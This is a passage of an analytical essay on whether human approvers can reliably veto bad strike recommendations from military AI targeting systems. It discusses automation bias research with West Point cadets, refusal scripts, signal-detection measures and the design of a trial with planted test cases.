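Giving approvers more time would not solve every problem. Early reports claimed that people checking the output of Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested targets in Gaza, had only seconds for each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted, but they make this point in a footnote that relies on a newspaper report. If they are right, an approver who wanted to stop a doubtful strike would have had to object to the commanders' general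 rule about confidence levels, which is harder than pointing out a single mistake.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a September congressional hearing doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for units to work from because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

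Before buying a course, an armed force should therefore measure how many recommendations each approver handles in a shift, how long each decision takes, and what evidence the approver opens before deciding. Some of this may already be in the system's logs.

### Four conditions for a veto

An approver can stop a bad strike only if they notice the error, judge the strike to be wrong, are willing to refuse, and are not overridden.

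| What has to happen | How it can fail | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The approver notices the error | All the information on the screen points the same way | Independent sources, more time, fewer targets per shift |
| The approver judges the strike to be wrong | The approver sees something odd but assumes the system or the commander knows better | Practice on cases with known answers, access to the underlying evidence |
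| The approver is willing to refuse | The approver fears the commander or expects a refusal to be futile | A script, rehearsal, protection for those who object |
| The refusal holds | The commander overrules it or asks somebody else | Limits on who can overrule a veto, a record of every refusal |

A script mainly affects an approver's willingness to refuse. It can help a little with judgment if the approver uses it to ask for the commander's reasons, and a last step that brings in another officer may help the refusal stand. It does almost nothing for an approver who has seen no sign of trouble.

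Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a case from before AI targeting, when he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. He was in command and could have said no, but every report agreed and he trusted his men. Training in how to refuse would not have given him a reason to doubt the reports. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting machines make the decision.

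The chance of a veto is the product of four probabilities:

P(veto) = notice × judge × refuse × hold,

where each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have succeeded.

As an illustration, suppose that approvers notice 20 percent of bad recommendations, correctly judge every error they notice, and always make a refusal hold. Suppose also that training raises their willingness to refuse from 38 to 78 percent, the rise in speaking up that Chen and colleagues found among nurses. Vetoes of bad recommendations rise from

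0.20 × 0.38 ≈ 8 percent

to

0.20 × 0.78 ≈ 16 percent.

The course has doubled the number of vetoes, but approvers still stop only 16 percent of the bad recommendations. Even if they were always willing to refuse, they would stop only 20 percent. Without the course, their willingness to refuse would stay at 38 percent, but they would stop 15 percent if they were helped to notice 40 percent of errors. With both the course and that help, they would stop 31 percent.

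The 20 percent figure is invented, though only five of the 34 students in the second Alberta test noticed the doctor's dirty gloves. The nurses' figures also don't fit the calculation closely, because some of the silent nurses may have missed the error. If so, the 38 percent already accounts for unnoticed errors, and the calculation counts them twice.

### Automation bias among West Point cadets

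Even an approver who has time to check a machine's recommendation may accept it without checking enough, a tendency called automation bias. This bias can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues found little research on how soldiers behave when they use AI systems.

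Their own experiment, which they describe as the first direct one on automation bias in a military population, took place in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger, from nine countries, who had attended university and had done the same exercise in 2022.

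In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did in 9.0 percent. Both figures appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. In a regression limited to wrong advice, the shares were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

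So wrong advice changed a cadet's answer about one time in twelve. This figure leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the machine and saw no reason to change their answer. In a real approval, someone who shared the machine's mistake would approve a bad strike.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This would be a major drawback of caution, but the figure is hard to believe. About half of the 516 cadet trials in the analysis, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the researchers count 229 rejections. If cadets had rejected advice that contradicted them in all 229, their first answers would have been wrong almost nine times in ten. In practice rounds, they had been right 77 percent of the time. The count probably includes many trials in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

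Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain why cadets resisted bad advice better than the public, but acknowledge that they can't prove it, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were more often male, took the test three years later and were better at identifying aircraft than the public, who got only 52 percent right in practice. The gap in resisting bad advice remained after the regression controlled for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and experience with it. Experience and knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so lessons about AI are less likely to account for the cadets' advantage.

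The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when their adviser had undergone "extensive testing" and 4.6 percent when its testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, but Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Approvers may therefore find it hardest to catch the rare mistakes of a very good targeting system.

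The experiment was also easier than real approval because participants committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation. A real approver may see the machine's chosen target first and then look for reasons to agree. No commander was waiting for an answer either, so the cadets' results don't measure willingness to refuse.

One simple remedy would be for the software to show the approver the images and ask for an identification before revealing its own. That fits research, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which the most effective measures against automation bias made people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Training could use the same routine, with enough wrong recommendations in the practice set that an approver who always agrees scores badly. This would teach approvers to check recommendations, which a graded assertiveness script does not.

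### Refusing an order the superior intends

Most studies of speaking up concern a mistake that the superior would want to correct. A captain who has sunk below the glide slope doesn't want to hit the ground, so making him aware of the danger is usually enough. But an approver may have to refuse a strike that the commander understands and still wants. If both know that a family lives next door to the target and the commander considers the risk acceptable, mentioning the family again gives the commander no new information. A first officer who stays silent may also die in the crash, whereas an approver may be far from the people a strike would kill.

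In the closest evidence, an experiment by Sydor and colleagues, a superior deliberately ordered trainees to give unwanted blood, and most obeyed. The experiment varied the team's hierarchy but not the trainees' preparation, so a script might have helped some of them. Still, it is a poor basis for assuming that skills learned for challenging a captain's unintended mistakes will carry over to a commander's deliberate decisions.

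An approver's script would at least need a different ending from CUS, whose last line, "this is a safety issue", would leave it unclear whether the approver had refused. An approver might first ask, "What shows that this building is still in military use?" and then say, "I can't confirm that from these images." The last step would be a refusal, such as "I am not approving this strike without a picture from today." The approver would record the reason and call a named officer outside the commander's team.

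The armed force also has to decide what an approver's refusal means in law. Soldiers generally have to obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones, but many orders to attack doubtful targets fall between the two. If withholding approval counts as disobedience whenever the order turns out to have been lawful, approvers have to be sure an order is unlawful before they can act on a doubt. A better rule would treat approval as a separate judgment that no one can order an approver to give.

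Even a firm refusal fails if the commander can simply ask someone else. As a second illustration, suppose that a commander can put the same bad target to five approvers and needs only one yes. All five recognise that the strike is wrong, each has a 78 percent chance of refusing, and they decide independently. The chance that all five refuse is

0.78⁵ ≈ 0.29.

All five approvers refuse, blocking the strike, 29 percent of the time. Each would have to refuse 87 percent of the time to block half of such strikes. If each had only a 20 percent chance of noticing the error, as in the earlier illustration, and refused at the original rate after noticing it, all five would refuse about once in 11,000 cases.

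Real approvers don't decide independently. Some will find it easier to refuse after a colleague has, which raises the chance of a block. But a commander who knows the staff can start by asking the person who always says yes.

Changing the approval rule would do more than further training. If the first refusal stood unless a senior officer outside the team overturned it in writing, the commander could no longer keep asking until somebody agreed. In the illustration, the first approver would block 78 percent of the strikes, minus those the senior officer let through. If a strike needed all five approvals, even untrained approvers, each refusing 38 percent of the time, would block it 91 percent of the time. But any one of the five could also block a justified strike by mistake.

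### More vetoes or better ones

A test of training has to count how often approvers veto good recommendations as well as bad ones, because an approver who vetoed everything would stop every bad strike but make the system useless. Rejecting the system's output isn't always safe, either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

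Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate skill from readiness to say no. Imagine that every recommendation leaves the approver with some degree of suspicion, and that the approver vetoes it when suspicion passes a certain threshold. Good recommendations produce suspicion that follows one bell curve. Bad ones produce a second curve of the same width, centred higher if the approver has any ability to tell them apart. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is

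d′ = z(share of bad recommendations vetoed) − z(share of good recommendations vetoed),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p below it. A d′ of zero means the approver is guessing. Better checking pushes the curves apart and raises d′. Encouragement to refuse may only lower the threshold, in which case vetoes of good and bad recommendations both increase.

For a third illustration, suppose that approvers veto 20 percent of bad recommendations and 5 percent of good ones before a course, and 40 and 16 percent afterwards. Then

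before: d′ = −0.84 − (−1.64) = 0.80

after: d′ = −0.25 − (−0.99) = 0.74.

The course made approvers more willing to refuse strikes, but no better at telling bad strikes from acceptable ones. Their d′, which measures that ability, fell slightly, though in a trial of ordinary size so small a fall could easily be chance. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that the course doubled vetoes of bad strikes.

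Whether the change is still worth having depends on how common bad recommendations are and what a mistaken veto costs. With 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them bad, the same percentages give these results:

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations vetoed, out of 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Good recommendations vetoed, out of 950 | 48 | 152 |
| Share of all vetoes that were right | 17% | 12% |

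The course stops ten more bad strikes and just over 100 more good ones. Most people would accept that trade if a mistaken veto only means that someone takes another look at a building that will still be there tomorrow, but a ship's crew with a missile coming towards them could not. Over time, a commander who learns that seven vetoes in eight are mistaken may also start to overrule them by habit, in which case greater willingness to veto would make refusals less likely to hold.

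### A test with planted cases

Airports already test people in a similar job. Software inserts artificial images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener flags them. Screeners know that this happens but not when, so the test measures how they perform on an ordinary shift. A screener who stopped every bag would catch every planted gun, so the score also counts ordinary bags stopped by mistake.

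The method needs three changes for approvers. First, the trial would be safest in a long exercise with realistic shifts and no live weapons, because a screener who misses an artificial gun harms nobody, but a planted target must never reach a weapon. The White House memorandum calls for an AI test range for national security, which might be suitable. Second, a commander should press for the strike in some of the approvers' cases, since no boss urges screeners to let a bag through. Third, the researchers should withhold feedback until the trial is over. Airport software usually tells screeners at once whether they caught a planted image, which also trains them.

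A good trial would assign approvers at random to four groups. One would learn a graded script, one would practise checking recommendations, one would do both, and the controls would do neither. All four would get the usual instruction on the system and the same total hours of training, with the controls spending the extra time on something unrelated. Comparing the groups would show whether the script has any benefit beyond that of practice in checking.

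The planted cases should come in matched pairs. For example, the latest image might show military vehicles outside a building in one version and children arriving for school in the other, with the software's recommendation and stated confidence unchanged. Each approver would see only one version of each pair. Real errors may be rare, so the planted cases should be rare too. Someone who sees a bad target every ten minutes will be far more watchful than someone who has seen only good ones for a month.

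Some bad cases should contain a mistake the commander would want to catch, and others a strike the commander knowingly intends. In the second kind, if a participant refuses, the actor playing the commander should push back twice, using the same words with everyone, and then ask another approver. The researchers can record how many people refused, how many gave way, and how many refusals stopped the strike.

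Approvers would agree months earlier to take part in unannounced tests, without knowing which skill the researchers were studying. Some will still suspect that a pushy commander is an actor, and may be braver than they would be in a real operation. At the end, the researchers should ask each approver what they noticed and whether they suspected an actor. They should keep everyone in the main analysis, but also report the results without those who guessed.

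The main results should be the shares of bad and good recommendations vetoed in each group, along with d′. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent in vetoes of bad recommendations, the trial would need about 80 people with the script and 80 without it, if each met one planted bad case. The same chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 16 percent in vetoes of good recommendations would require about 120 with the script and 120 without it. The trial would therefore need about 240 approvers, split into four equal groups, two of which learn the script. Giving each person several cases would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because a timid approver is likely to be timid every time.

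Six months later, the researchers should run the test again with new cases, different commanders and no refresher beforehand. They should start with more than 240 people, because some will leave for other postings, and report how many left each group. If the force plans to run refreshers, it could give them to a randomly chosen half after this second test and test again a few months later.

The force should decide and record before the trial how many extra mistaken vetoes it would accept for each bad strike stopped. Otherwise, supporters and critics of the course will each quote only the vetoes that support their view.
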